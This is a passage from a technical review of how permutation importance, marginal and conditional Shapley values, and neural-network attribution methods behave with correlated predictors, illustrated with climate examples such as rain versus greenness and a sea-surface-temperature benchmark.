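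$$t=\sqrt{\text{refitting}}\;\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\sigma^2}}.$$

For the earlier 40-year record, rain's refitting score of 0.0975 gives *t* = 0.312 × √39 = 1.95, although its true coefficient is 1. A low refitting score therefore does not rule out a large coefficient.

The derivation by Bladen and colleagues depends on how much of a removed predictor's coefficient the remaining predictors absorb. They present the formula for this as a conjecture that fits their simulations, but for least squares it is exact in large samples, because it equals the slope from regressing the removed predictor on the others. The scores from their random forests broadly followed the linear theory, though refitting scores tended to fall below it when collinearity was weak and above it when collinearity was strong. The simulated outcome was always a linear function of the predictors, so the results provide little evidence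 about thresholds or interactions, which are common in fire and flood data.

### Climates absent from the training data

In the example's data, rain and greenness differ by more than one standard deviation in about 0.16% of months. Shuffling rain raises that share to about 48%. Permutation importance therefore tests the model largely on climates absent from its training data, such as very dry months with lush vegetation. With real predictors, some of the new combinations are physically impossible, such as deep snow at 30°C.

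For *f* = *P* this does no harm, because the formula holds everywhere. A flexible model has to extrapolate, and the training data place almost no constraint on what it predicts there. Hooker and Mentch tested the consequences on an outcome they constructed themselves:

$$y=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0\,x_6+0.5\,x_7+0.8\,x_8+1.2\,x_9+1.5\,x_{10}+\text{noise}.$$

All ten predictors were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and only *x*₁ and *x*₂ were correlated. The researchers trained random forests, small neural networks and linear regressions on 2,000 observations, and repeated this 50 times. Without correlation, all three kinds of model ranked the predictors correctly. At a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked *x*₁ and *x*₂ above *x*₃, *x*₄ and *x*₅, although all five have the same coefficient, and frequently above *x*₉, which has a larger one. The linear regressions still ranked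 them correctly. In a variant where *x*₁ and *x*₂ had a coefficient of only 0.8, more data reduced the overstatement of their importance but did not eliminate it at strong correlations, even with 5,000 observations.

A smaller experiment shows how shuffling can give an irrelevant predictor a positive score. The outcome was *x*₁ plus noise, and *x*₂ had no effect but correlated with *x*₁ at 0.9. The forest's predictions depended only on *x*₁ within the cloud of data, but outside it they also changed with *x*₂. A tree predicts by averaging the training observations in the same compartment as the new point. Few observations have a high *x*₁ and a low *x*₂, so the compartment for such a point extends into regions with more data. Depending on which predictor the tree split, the observations it averages have either high values of both predictors or low values of both. Shuffling *x*₂ moves many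 points into these sparse regions, which changes their predictions and gives *x*₂ a positive score. Neural networks behaved differently. The predictions of 100 networks trained in the same way agreed near the data but diverged away from it, and this variation also inflates the scores.

Forests favour correlated predictors partly because of how trees choose their splits, and not only because of extrapolation. Strobl and colleagues simulated twelve predictors, of which the first four correlated at 0.9. The fourth had a coefficient of zero, while the fifth and sixth were uncorrelated with the rest and had coefficients of −5. When the trees could choose among several candidates, they used the fourth predictor for their first split more often than the fifth or sixth. The first split depends on how strongly each predictor alone is associated with the outcome, and the fourth predictor's correlation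 with the first three gives it a covariance with the outcome of 10.8, against −5 for the fifth. Later splits removed most but not all of this advantage. Because the forest does use the fourth predictor, a better shuffling scheme cannot fully correct the ranking.

Shuffling a predictor without regard to its correlations can greatly inflate its importance score, even in ordinary data. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to a standard dataset of Boston house prices, and it explained about 92% of the variance in test data. Freely shuffling a zoning variable raised the error by about 220, although the variance of the prices is only about 84. The model's interaction terms multiply predictors, and these products can become very large at combinations absent from the data.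 When the shuffle respected the correlations, the score was 0.72. A random forest fitted to the same data was affected much less, plausibly because it averages observed prices and so cannot predict one outside their range.

### Remedies and their costs

Hooker and Mentch propose four replacements for the free shuffle. One is the conditional shuffle, and the other three refit the model, either without the predictor, on data with the predictor shuffled freely, or on data with it redrawn conditionally. In the last two, the model can learn to ignore the altered column. In their simulations, all four ranked the predictors in roughly the same order and lowered the scores of *x*₁ and *x*₂ when these were correlated.

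They also used data on hourly bicycle rentals to compare the forest's default permutation score with the score from shuffling a predictor and retraining the model. Temperature ranked high by the default score but quite low after retraining, presumably because the season and other predictors carry much of the same information. A researcher looking for physical influences would have put temperature near the top using the default score but might have dropped it after retraining, and neither ranking can establish whether warm weather makes people cycle.

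Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the correct scores for the ten-predictor simulation under a conditional shuffle. As the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, the correct score of *x*₁ and *x*₂ falls from 0.1667 to 0.0332. Free shuffling gave values near 0.1667 for the linear model and the neural network, and higher values for the forest. The researchers treat all of these as errors, which is too strong for the linear model because 0.1667 is the correct score for a free shuffle of the true equation. The forest's inflated score is wrong under either definition.

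A conditional shuffle also needs a model of how the predictors depend on one another, and a poor model reintroduces extrapolation. One common method predicts rain from the other predictors, shuffles the residuals and adds them back to the predictions. This works in the normally distributed example, but with real rainfall it can produce negative amounts. Borgonovo and colleagues first convert each predictor's ranks to a normal distribution, shuffle the residuals there and convert back, which keeps every new value within the observed range. They prove that the new data have the right joint distribution if the dependence between the predictors is that of a multivariate normal (a Gaussian copula). Seasonal hysteresis, where the same rainfall goes with different greenness in spring and autumn, could violate that assumption. Their second method uses knockoffs, artificial copies of the predictors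 that imitate their correlations. For the Boston zoning variable, it gave a score of 54, compared with 0.72 from the residual method. Both are meant to be conditional scores, so a study that reports one should also report how it modelled the dependence.

Strobl and colleagues wrote in 2008 that the conditional score reflects the true impact of each predictor more reliably. But in the simulations of *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (2010), the conditional score was usually higher for strong uncorrelated predictors than for equally strong correlated ones, the reverse of the usual bias. Neither pattern matched the equation that had generated the data. By 2020 Debeer and Strobl no longer held that any score captures true importance. They treat the algorithm's threshold as a way to adjust the score between a predictor's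 value on its own and its value on top of the others, and they leave the setting to the research question. An agency choosing a single satellite product would want to know the product's value on its own, while one adding a product to an existing network would want to know how much it adds.

### When correlation lowers the score: cloud types

Correlated predictors can also score too low. Kaps, Lauer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine-learned Cloud Classes from Satellite data for Process-oriented Climate Model Evaluation*, trained a random forest to estimate how much of a grid cell each of eight cloud types covers. The predictors were surface temperature and seven cloud properties, including cloud-top pressure, optical thickness, water content and particle size. Permuting surface temperature and cloud-top pressure had the largest effects. The researchers had not expected surface temperature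 to score so high. They noted that each of the seven cloud properties had a correlation of at least 0.69 in absolute value with another predictor, and that this might have raised surface temperature's relative score.

The arithmetic supports that explanation. If a model spreads one signal equally over *k* nearly identical predictors, each with a weight of 1/*k*, shuffling one of them raises the error by only 2/*k*² times the signal's variance. With three such predictors and a signal variance of 1, each scores 0.22 and the three scores sum to 0.67, whereas a single predictor carrying the whole signal would score 2. An uncorrelated predictor with half the effect scores 0.5 and outranks all three. Correlation can therefore raise or lower a permutation score, depending on how the fitted model distributes its weight and how badly it extrapolates.

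Surface temperature may also rank above optical thickness because it varies with latitude and season, and so partly indicates where and when the clouds formed. The forest received no information about location. Refitting would help to separate these possible explanations. When Kaps and colleagues refitted the model without optical thickness, the explained variance fell from 0.837 to 0.755, a substantial loss for a predictor that ranked below surface temperature. But every predictor set in their results table includes surface temperature, so it is unclear how much accuracy the forest would lose without it.

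### Which association each measure can establish

In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) worked out what a researcher can conclude about the data from a nonzero score. They distinguish predictors that are informative on their own from those that are still informative when all the other predictors, or a chosen set of them, are known.

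| Measure | What a nonzero score establishes | Required condition |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | The predictor is informative on its own | Among cases with the same outcome, it is independent of the other predictors |
| Training on the predictor alone | The predictor is informative on its own | The model is the best possible for its loss function |
| Conditional permutation | It adds information to all the others | None, if the conditional shuffle is correct |
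| Leave-one-covariate-out | It adds information to all the others | Both models are the best possible for the loss function |

These rules concern exact scores. Estimates from finite data are almost never exactly zero, so a study also needs a measure of their uncertainty.

Rain and greenness fail the condition for permutation importance, as most climate predictors would. When the condition fails, a predictor can score high even if it is unrelated to the outcome. Ewald and colleagues prove this with two identical predictors that are unrelated to the outcome and a model *f* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. The model always predicts zero, which is the best possible prediction. Shuffling *x*₁ stops the terms from cancelling and gives *x*₁ a score of 2. The same thing happened when they trained a regression on simulated data. The fitted model contained the terms 0.36*x*₁ − 0.36*x*₂ for two nearly identical, irrelevant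 predictors, yet it explained 99.7% of the variance in the test data, so they could not have detected the problem from its accuracy.

In the running example, training on one predictor at a time gives rain a score of 1 and greenness a score of 0.90, so each is informative on its own. Leave-one-covariate-out gives rain 0.0975 and greenness 0, so only rain adds information that the other predictor lacks. Readers would learn far more from a report of both sets of scores than from either ranking.

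A score near zero needs equally careful interpretation. In the same simulation by Ewald and colleagues, the outcome was *x*₄ + *x*₅ + *x*₄*x*₅ plus noise, and *x*₃ was closely correlated with *x*₄. They state that only *x*₅ is associated with the outcome once all the other predictors are known. But *x*₄ is too, because it enters the equation directly and *x*₃ is not an exact copy of it. If the noise is read as their reported test error suggests, the part of *x*₄ that *x*₃ misses has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the conditional score of *x*₄ would be only about 1% of that of *x*₅. A driver that is closely correlated with another predictor can therefore look irrelevant, even to the specialists who wrote the equation. Squared error also misses effects on variability. A predictor that makes floods more variable without changing their average size scores zero, because the best prediction of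 the average does not use it.

In *Relative Feature Importance*, König, Molnar and colleagues (2020) shuffle a predictor while preserving its relationship with a set of variables that the researcher chooses. If the set is empty, the result is ordinary permutation importance, and if it contains all the other predictors, the result is the conditional version. The set can also include variables that the model never used. For climate data, the calendar month is an obvious choice. If a model predicts an outcome from a single standardised series, 80% of whose variance is seasonal, and the outcome equals the series plus noise, a free shuffle gives a score of 2. Shuffling only within each calendar month gives 0.4, which reflects the 20% of the variance that is not seasonal. If other correlated predictors are left out of the set, the shuffle can still create unrealistic combinations, which König and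 colleagues consider useful for learning how the model would behave under unusual inputs.

Meeting these conditions does not make an association a physical effect. In the earlier example with noisy rain gauges, leave-one-covariate-out would give greenness a score of 0.10 and measured rain 0.03, even with unlimited data and the best possible models. A perfect conditional shuffle would double both scores. Greenness scores higher because it adds information to the gauge readings, even though it is only a proxy.

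## What do marginal and conditional Shapley values each say?

Shapley values raise the same problem as permutation importance, because the model must have a value for every predictor, even those the calculation treats as missing. In the rain and greenness example, the model ignores greenness, so marginal filling gives it none of the credit, but conditional filling gives it 40%.

### Two value functions

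Let *S* be the set of known predictors, *x*<sub>S</sub> their values in the case under study, and *X*<sub>R</sub> the remaining predictors. The two value functions are

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(x_S,X_R)\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(x_S,X_R)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

Both versions average the model's output over possible values of the missing predictors. The marginal version takes those values from the whole dataset, usually by copying them from randomly chosen rows. Values copied from the same row are consistent with each other but may not be consistent with the known predictors. The conditional version uses only cases in which the known predictors have the values *x*<sub>S</sub>. The two versions agree when *S* is empty and when it contains every predictor, so both sets of scores add up to the same total.

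Marginal Shapley values are often called "interventional" or "off-manifold", and conditional values are often called "observational" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the region of realistic inputs.

Take the model *f* = *P* with a correlation of *r* = 0.8, in a month when rain and greenness are both one standard deviation above normal (*P* = *V* = 1). The marginal and conditional versions differ in only one of the four outputs they need, the one for greenness alone. The marginal version gives 0 for this output because average rain over the whole dataset is 0. The conditional version gives 0.8 because that is the average rain in months with *V* = 1.

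| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither predictor | 0 | 0 |
| Output with rain alone | 1 | 1 |
| Output with greenness alone | 0 | 0.8 |
| Output with both | 1 | 1 |
| Rain adds, if it comes first / second | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0.2 |
| Greenness adds, if it comes first / second | 0 / 0 | 0.8 / 0 |
| **Shapley value of rain** | **1** | **0.6** |
| **Shapley value of greenness** | **0** | **0.4** |

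For other months, the conditional scores are *P* − *rV*/2 for rain and *rV*/2 for greenness. In a dry month on an irrigated field, with *P* = −1 and *V* = 1, the model predicts −1. The marginal scores are −1 and 0, and the conditional scores are −1.4 and 0.4. The positive score for greenness means that someone who knew only the greenness would have expected an above-average prediction. Greenness did not raise the prediction itself, because the model has no term for it.

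Conditional Shapley values don't depend on why two predictors are correlated. Two series that share only a seasonal cycle can also have a correlation of 0.8, and if a model used only one of them, the other would still get the same 40%.

### The argument for marginal values

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined it with the conditional average. Because that average is hard to compute, they approximated it with the marginal one, assuming the predictors were independent. Other researchers then disagreed about whether the definition or the approximation was the mistake.

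Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal approximation. Their simplest example has two binary predictors that are always equal, and a model that returns the first. When both are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average, and the conditional version attributes half of that difference to the predictor the model ignores. They consider this plainly wrong as a description of the model.

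Their argument distinguishes a physical quantity from the number entered for it in the program. No weather could change July's rain without affecting anything connected to it, but a researcher can edit the rainfall column of an input file and leave the greenness column unchanged. If the researcher fixes some inputs this way and lets the others vary as they usually do, the average output is exactly the marginal value function. This holds whatever the physical relationship between rain and greenness, because each input acts directly on the program's output.

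The word "interventional" is easy to misread in a geoscience paper because the intervention changes the model's input file, not the physical system. If training had produced *f* = *V* instead, the marginal scores would be 0 for rain and 1 for greenness. Those scores would be correct for the model, because its output changes when someone edits the greenness column, even though greenness is only a proxy. Marginal scores match the physical mechanism only if the model has learned that mechanism.

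Janzing and colleagues also ran numerical tests on linear models, in which marginal scores were more accurate than conditional ones. These tests add little to the argument because the researchers defined the correct score as each coefficient times the predictor's distance from its mean, which is the formula for the marginal score of a linear model.

### The argument for conditional values

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that marginal values depend on the model's behavior on unrealistic inputs. When *P* = 1 in the example, greenness is below −0.4 in only about 2% of real months, but in 34% of the marginal draws. A flexible model has to extrapolate to such inputs, as it does under a free permutation. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier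 that tends to output "dog" when many pixels are black. If the explanation method blacks out missing pixels, this tendency can strongly affect the explanation of a real dog picture.

Frye and colleagues tested the objection on a problem with a known answer. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each, and 1% of the points were outliers. In a normal point, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five features read the opposite value. An outlier detector classified every point correctly, so a good explanation of an outlier should give its five highest scores to those five features. Marginal explanations failed to do so in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while conditional explanations failed far less often.

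This is better evidence than the linear tests, because the correct answer does not come from either formula. But the task favours the conditional version, because the detector flags unusual combinations of features and marginal filling creates such combinations. The researchers also calculated the conditional values from the distribution that had generated the data, which nobody has for a real climate record.

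They also showed that marginal scores can hide what a model does. They trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when only the person's recorded sex changed. The original and retrained networks agreed on 98.5% of the data. The marginal score of sex fell to zero in the retrained network, although that network could still infer sex from the other inputs. The conditional scores of sex were similar for both networks.

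The same contrast appears among the near-equal models of rain and greenness with *r* = 0.95. These are their scores for a month with *P* = *V* = 1.

| Model | Marginal: rain, greenness | Conditional: rain, greenness |
|---|---|---|
| *f* = *P* | 1, 0 | 0.525, 0.475 |
| *f* = *V* | 0, 1 | 0.475, 0.525 |
| *f* = (*P* + *V*)/2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| *f* = 2*P* − *V* | 2, −1 | 0.575, 0.425 |

Conditional scores remove most of the disagreement between models because they depend only on predictions for realistic inputs, where the models nearly agree. But they also barely show which input each model uses. An agency whose satellite is failing needs to know whether its model is closer to *f* = *P* or *f* = *V*, and the conditional scores are nearly the same for both. The conditional score for greenness is also near one half in all four models, although its physical effect is zero.

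For the best possible model, conditional scores describe how much each predictor helps to predict the outcome, averaged over the orders in which one might learn the predictors. In the first example, the conditional output for greenness alone is 0.8, which is also what the best model trained on greenness alone would predict. Frye and colleagues checked this interpretation on a drug-use survey, using a random forest to predict one yes-or-no answer from ten others. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten predictors and measured the average gain in accuracy from adding each predictor. The gains agreed with the conditional scores of the original forest. This interpretation fails for a poor model. For *f* = *V* with *r* = 0.8, the conditional output for rain alone is 0.8, but the best model trained on rain alone would predict 1.

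### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither version is right in general. Marginal values describe the particular model, while conditional values also reflect the correlations in the data. The paper supports this with one example for each.

They argue for marginal values using the example of a loan applicant who wants to know why a bank's model rejected them. The researchers trained a logistic regression on data from a lending website, ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional scores, and set up to ten features to their averages, starting at the top of each ranking. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This follows from the arithmetic of logistic regression, because setting one input to its average changes the predicted log odds by exactly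 that input's marginal score. The example still illustrates that changing an input the model ignores cannot change the bank's decision.

In the example for conditional values, the researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a lasso, which tends to keep one of several correlated predictors and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional rather than marginal scores recovered more of the 40 true genes at each position in the list.

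The rain example shows why this works and what its drawback is. If a lasso kept greenness and dropped rain, so that *f* = *V*, then with *r* = 0.8 rain would have a marginal score of 0 and a conditional score of 0.4. The conditional score would put the true driver back on the list. But if the lasso correctly kept rain, greenness would also get a conditional score of 0.4 and join the list as a false candidate. Biologists can remove false candidates by testing the genes in a laboratory, but climate scientists can rarely run the equivalent experiment, so a longer list of candidates is less useful to them.

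Chen and colleagues spread credit among correlated predictors more quickly by replacing the lasso with an elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties and tends to share weight among such predictors. Marginal scores for the elastic net recovered the true genes about as well as conditional scores for the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

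Conditional scores also depend on which predictors the researcher explains. Chen and colleagues trained a model of five-year mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received credit and the other scores became relatively smaller. Similarly, for *f* = *P*, rain scores 1 when it is the only predictor explained and 0.6 when greenness is added. A study could therefore lower rainfall's score by including another satellite product that the model never uses.

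The two versions agree when the predictors are independent, so Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting a model in terms of independent factors, which can be done in more than one way. Replacing greenness with the part of it that rain does not predict, *V* − 0.8*P*, leaves the model as *f* = *P*, with scores of 1 for rain and 0 for the remainder of greenness. Replacing rain with the part of it that greenness does not predict, *P* − 0.8*V*, gives the same model as *f* = (*P* − 0.8*V*) + 0.8*V*, with scores of 0.2 for the remainder of rain and 0.8 for greenness. Averaging the two sets of scores gives the conditional Shapley values, 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for greenness. The data cannot determine which rewriting is physically right, so methods such as *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) use causal knowledge to decide.

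### Estimating the conditional distribution

Marginal values need only the dataset and the model, while conditional values also need an estimate of how the missing predictors are distributed given each possible set of known ones. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) keeps KernelSHAP's efficient way of computing Shapley values but replaces its independence assumption with several ways to estimate these distributions.

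The Gaussian method assumes that the predictors are jointly normal. For two predictors with means *μ* and standard deviations *σ*, the expected rain at a given greenness *v* is

$$\mathbb E[P\mid V=v]=\mu_P+r\,\frac{\sigma_P}{\sigma_V}\,(v-\mu_V),$$

which gives the 0.8 in the worked example. The copula method applies the Gaussian formulas after the same rank conversion that Borgonovo and colleagues used for their conditional shuffle.

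The empirical method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It gives each row of the training data a weight that depends on how closely its known predictors match those of the case under study:

$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

Here *D* is the distance between the known values, scaled by their variances and correlations, and *h* is a bandwidth that the user sets. The method then fills in the missing predictors from each row and takes the weighted average of the model's outputs. In the worked example with unlimited data, the score of greenness is 0.4/(1 + *h*²), which falls from 0.396 at a bandwidth of 0.1 to 0.2 at a bandwidth of 1. With a very large bandwidth, all rows count almost equally and the score approaches the marginal score of 0.

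Frye and colleagues used neural networks instead. Their generative method learns to describe each data point by a few hidden variables, infers those variables from the known predictors, and then generates plausible values for the missing predictors. Their other method doesn't generate missing values. It trains a second network, called a surrogate, to reproduce the original model's output when some inputs are masked. The surrogate output that minimises the squared error is the conditional average.

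Both methods can be checked without knowing the true Shapley values, by measuring on held-out data how closely the estimate from a partial input matches the model's output for the full input. In the drug survey, Frye and colleagues could calculate the lowest achievable mean squared error, which was 0.0436. The surrogate reached 0.0441, the generative method 0.0536 and marginal filling 0.0634. The surrogate also had the lowest error on the other three datasets. However, it must be retrained for every new model, while one generative network can be reused for many models trained on the same data.

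### The error figures

Aas and colleagues tested their methods on simulated data, for which they could calculate the correct conditional values. They used three or ten predictors, linear and step-shaped relationships, and several distributions. For most designs, they repeated the experiment ten times, each time training a model on 2,000 new observations and explaining 100 predictions. In the linear test with three normally distributed predictors, all of the new methods beat KernelSHAP once the correlations exceeded 0.05. The Gaussian method generally did best in that test, while the empirical method did best when the data formed two separate clusters.

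The most relevant test for rainfall had ten skewed predictors with frequent extreme values. The outcome was a sum of step functions of nine of them plus a little noise, and the model was a set of boosted trees.

| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Empirical | 0.307 |
| Empirical for up to three known predictors, copula for more | 0.236 |
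| Empirical for up to three known predictors, Gaussian for more | 0.199 |

The combined methods did best because the empirical method works well when only a few predictors are known but runs out of similar rows as more are known. The copula method did worse than the Gaussian one even though the data were skewed, so reproducing each predictor's distribution correctly does not guarantee better scores.

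These errors measure distance from the conditional values, so they do not show that KernelSHAP computes marginal values badly. In the worked example, the marginal scores of 1 and 0 are exactly right under the marginal definition, yet they have an error of 0.4 by this measure. The table can help readers choose between estimates of the conditional values, and it shows how far apart the marginal and conditional values can be.

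Marginal and conditional Shapley values can disagree about whether features raise or lower a prediction. Aas and colleagues explained a model that predicted mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. When they estimated conditional values with a combined empirical and Gaussian method, one group of related features raised one customer's predicted risk more than any other group. With KernelSHAP, which estimates marginal values, the same group lowered it the most. The two methods gave similar scores for two features that were almost independent of the rest. The true values are unknown, so the example shows only that the choice between marginal and conditional values can reverse a conclusion.

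### What the software computes by default

Many papers report only that they used "SHAP", without specifying whether the Shapley values are marginal or conditional. KernelSHAP, in the SHAP Python package, computes marginal values. According to the package's documentation, it replaces a missing predictor with that predictor's values from a background dataset that the user supplies.

For tree models, the result depends on how the user calls the function. According to SHAP's current documentation, the default since version 0.47 is "auto", which computes marginal values if the user supplies a background dataset and otherwise uses a "path-dependent" mode. At a split on a missing predictor, that mode follows both branches and weights them by the number of training examples that went down each. Two researchers with the same forest could therefore get different scores if only one supplied background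 data. Another Python package, shapiq, uses the path-dependent mode for trees by default.

The path-dependent mode is not a conditional method, even though its weights come from the training data. If a tree never splits on greenness, this mode gives greenness a score of 0, while the conditional score is 0.4. Frye and colleagues found that its scores roughly followed the marginal ones, with extra credit for the most predictive feature, because trees tend to split on such features first. Consistent with this, Aas and colleagues found that TreeSHAP's error was almost the same as KernelSHAP's.

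SHAP software computes conditional values only when users request them. For linear models, SHAP offers a "correlation-dependent" setting, which assumes that the predictors are jointly normal. For other models, Aas and colleagues released their methods in the R package shapr. A flood or fire study that used a standard SHAP function with its default settings therefore almost certainly reported marginal or path-dependent scores.

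### Conditional values for Earth data

With only two predictors, even a short record can support a conditional estimate. Suppose a researcher has 40 independent years of rain and greenness with a correlation of 0.8 and knows their long-term averages. The Gaussian method estimates greenness's score of 0.4 with a standard error of about 0.05. The empirical method with a bandwidth of 0.1 has a standard error of about 0.16, because its weights effectively leave only three or four of the 40 years. The Gaussian method gets most of its precision from assuming normality, so its estimate is reliable only as far as that assumption holds.

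More predictors make the problem much harder. A burned-area model with fifteen predictors has 32,768 possible sets of known predictors, and the Gaussian method has to estimate 105 correlations. If a researcher uses 30 predictors to estimate another predictor from 40 years of data, the regression will appear to explain 77% of that predictor's variance on average, even if all the predictors are unrelated. The conditional method would then spread credit according to correlations that do not exist. For a network that takes a whole map as input, the Gaussian formula fails once the number of known grid cells reaches the number of years, because the estimated covariance matrix no longer has an inverse.

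Rainfall is also far from normally distributed. In a dry region, monthly rain might average 30 mm with a standard deviation of 40 mm. If greenness is 1.5 standard deviations below its mean and its correlation with rainfall is 0.8, the Gaussian formula gives an expected rainfall of −18 mm. The copula method avoids negative rain but has trouble with dry months, which are all zero and so cannot be ranked.

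In a global model, the relationship between rain and greenness varies from place to place. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 in half of the grid cells and 0 in the other half, with the same averages and variances everywhere. The pooled correlation is then 0.4. For a month with *V* = 1, the Gaussian method would give greenness a score of 0.2 everywhere, although the correct conditional score is 0.4 where the correlation is 0.8 and 0 elsewhere.

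Climate change can make a well-estimated relationship out of date. Suppose rising carbon dioxide makes vegetation one standard deviation greener while rainfall stays the same. In a month with average rain, *P* is 0 and *V* is now 1, and the model *f* = *P* predicts 0. In the old record, this level of greenness usually occurred with above-average rain, so a conditional method trained on that record gives greenness 0.4 and rain −0.4. If it were trained on data from the new climate, it would give both 0. The marginal scores are 0 in either case, though they too would shift if average rainfall changed.

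For these reasons, Higgs and colleagues warn that conditional SHAP relies on assumptions about the data's distribution that Earth system records rarely support well. In the applications they reviewed, researchers mentioned the problem of correlated predictors or tried to avoid it, but did not measure how much it distorted their scores. Running both marginal and conditional SHAP on the same fitted model would show how much each score depends on how correlation is treated.

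One way to avoid the problem is to remove correlated predictors before training. In a study of monsoon low-pressure systems described by Higgs and colleagues, Hunt and Turner (2024) removed predictors until no two had a correlation of 0.5 or more. With weaker correlations, the marginal and conditional scores differ less, but the result depends on which predictors remain. In the worked example, removing greenness leaves *f* = *P*, and rain scores 1. Removing rain leaves 0.8*V* as the best model, and greenness scores 0.8. The marginal and conditional scores are identical in both cases, but the second model explains 32% of the variance, compared with 50% for the first, and greenness, the proxy, receives all the attribution.

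## How accurate are explanations when the true contributions are known?

Researchers test the accuracy of attribution scores on synthetic data, where they know each predictor's true contribution, because nobody knows those contributions for a real flood or fire. In *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021), Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes built such a test from maps of sea surface temperature. In *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience* (2025), Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues used it to measure how the scores change as the correlation between predictors rises.

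### A climate problem with a known answer

The benchmark imitates a common task in seasonal forecasting, where a network receives a map of ocean temperatures and predicts one number, such as rainfall in some region. The researchers constructed it in six steps:

1. Divide the ocean into 458 grid cells of 10° by 10°, and calculate from monthly observations how strongly the temperatures in each pair of cells correlate.
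2. Draw a million artificial maps from a multivariate normal distribution with those correlations. Each value is an anomaly, or departure from the seasonal normal, with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Give every cell *i* its own function *C*ᵢ, which converts the cell's anomaly into a contribution.
4. Add up the contributions to get the target for each map:

$$F(x)=C_1(x_1)+C_2(x_2)+\cdots+C_{458}(x_{458}).$$

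5. Train a neural network on 900,000 of the maps and their targets, and keep 100,000 for testing.
6. Explain the network's predictions, and correlate each map of scores with the map of true contributions.

Each *C*ᵢ passes through zero and consists of six straight segments with different slopes. One cell might add 2 units when it is one standard deviation warmer than normal but subtract only 0.5 when it is one standard deviation colder. Real climates have this kind of asymmetry. For example, the effects of El Niño and La Niña outside the tropics are not equal and opposite. The researchers also drew the slopes with the same spatial correlations as the temperatures, so neighbouring cells have similar functions.

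Because the target is a sum, changing one cell's temperature from 0 to *x*ᵢ adds *C*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) to it, whatever the other cells' temperatures. That amount is the cell's true contribution relative to a baseline of zero. The training data contain only the maps and the totals, so the network has to infer the separate contributions.

The network was fully connected, meaning that every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. It explained slightly more than 99% of the variance in the test data, compared with 65% for a linear regression. These are the average correlations between its explanations and the truth:

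| Method | Score it gives a cell | Average correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The slope of the output with respect to the cell | About 0 |
| Smooth Gradient | The same slope, averaged over noisy copies of the map | About 0 |
| Input × Gradient | The slope times the cell's value | About 0.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | The cell's value times the average slope on the way from the baseline | About 0.8 |
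| Occlusion-1 | The change in output when the cell is set to zero | About 0.8 |

The two gradient methods score near zero because they measure how sensitive the model's output is to each cell. Across many maps, the anomalies are negative as often as positive, so a cell's slope alone does not determine the sign of its contribution.

The benchmark also exposed a fault in one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the prediction back through the network layer by layer. That version keeps only the positive signals at each layer. In one test map, it gave the whole Atlantic a positive score although the true contribution there was negative. A more basic version did as well as the best methods in the table.

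An average correlation of 0.8 is lower than the network's accuracy might suggest. It leaves about a third of the variation in the true map unexplained, since 0.8² = 0.64. A network can predict accurately and still assign contributions to the wrong cells when the cells are collinear. If two neighbouring cells have a correlation of 0.98 and only the first affects the target, a network that moves a quarter of the weight to the second still explains 99.75% of the variance. The explanation method can add its own errors. If a cell's function has a slope of 1 up to an anomaly of 1 and a slope of 3 beyond it, an anomaly of 2 contributes 4. Integrated Gradients would give 4, but Input × Gradient gives 2 × 3 = 6. The two methods still did about equally well, which suggests that most of the shortfall came from the network. The linear regression, also explained with Input × Gradient, averaged only about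 0.55.

### Raising the correlation

Krell and colleagues kept this design and varied the strength of the correlation. They used a slightly different grid, with 460 ocean cells, and started from the observed correlation matrix. They then strengthened it nine times by mixing in a matrix *J* whose entries are all 1:

$$\Sigma_i=(1-w_i)\,\Sigma_{i-1}+w_i\,J,\qquad w_i=0.1,\,0.2,\,\dots,\,0.9.$$

Following this recipe as printed raises the correlation between two initially uncorrelated cells to 0.10, 0.28, 0.50, 0.70, 0.85, 0.94, 0.98, 0.996 and finally 0.9996. At the last level, the temperature is almost uniform across each map.

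For each of the nine levels, the researchers made datasets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 maps, and trained ten networks on each dataset that differed only in their random starting weights. They used Gradient, Input × Gradient and KernelSHAP to explain the predictions of all 360 networks on 100 training maps and 100 validation maps. Gradient served as a sanity check, since it should not match the truth. They also tried LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each prediction, but dropped it because its agreement with the truth was practically zero.

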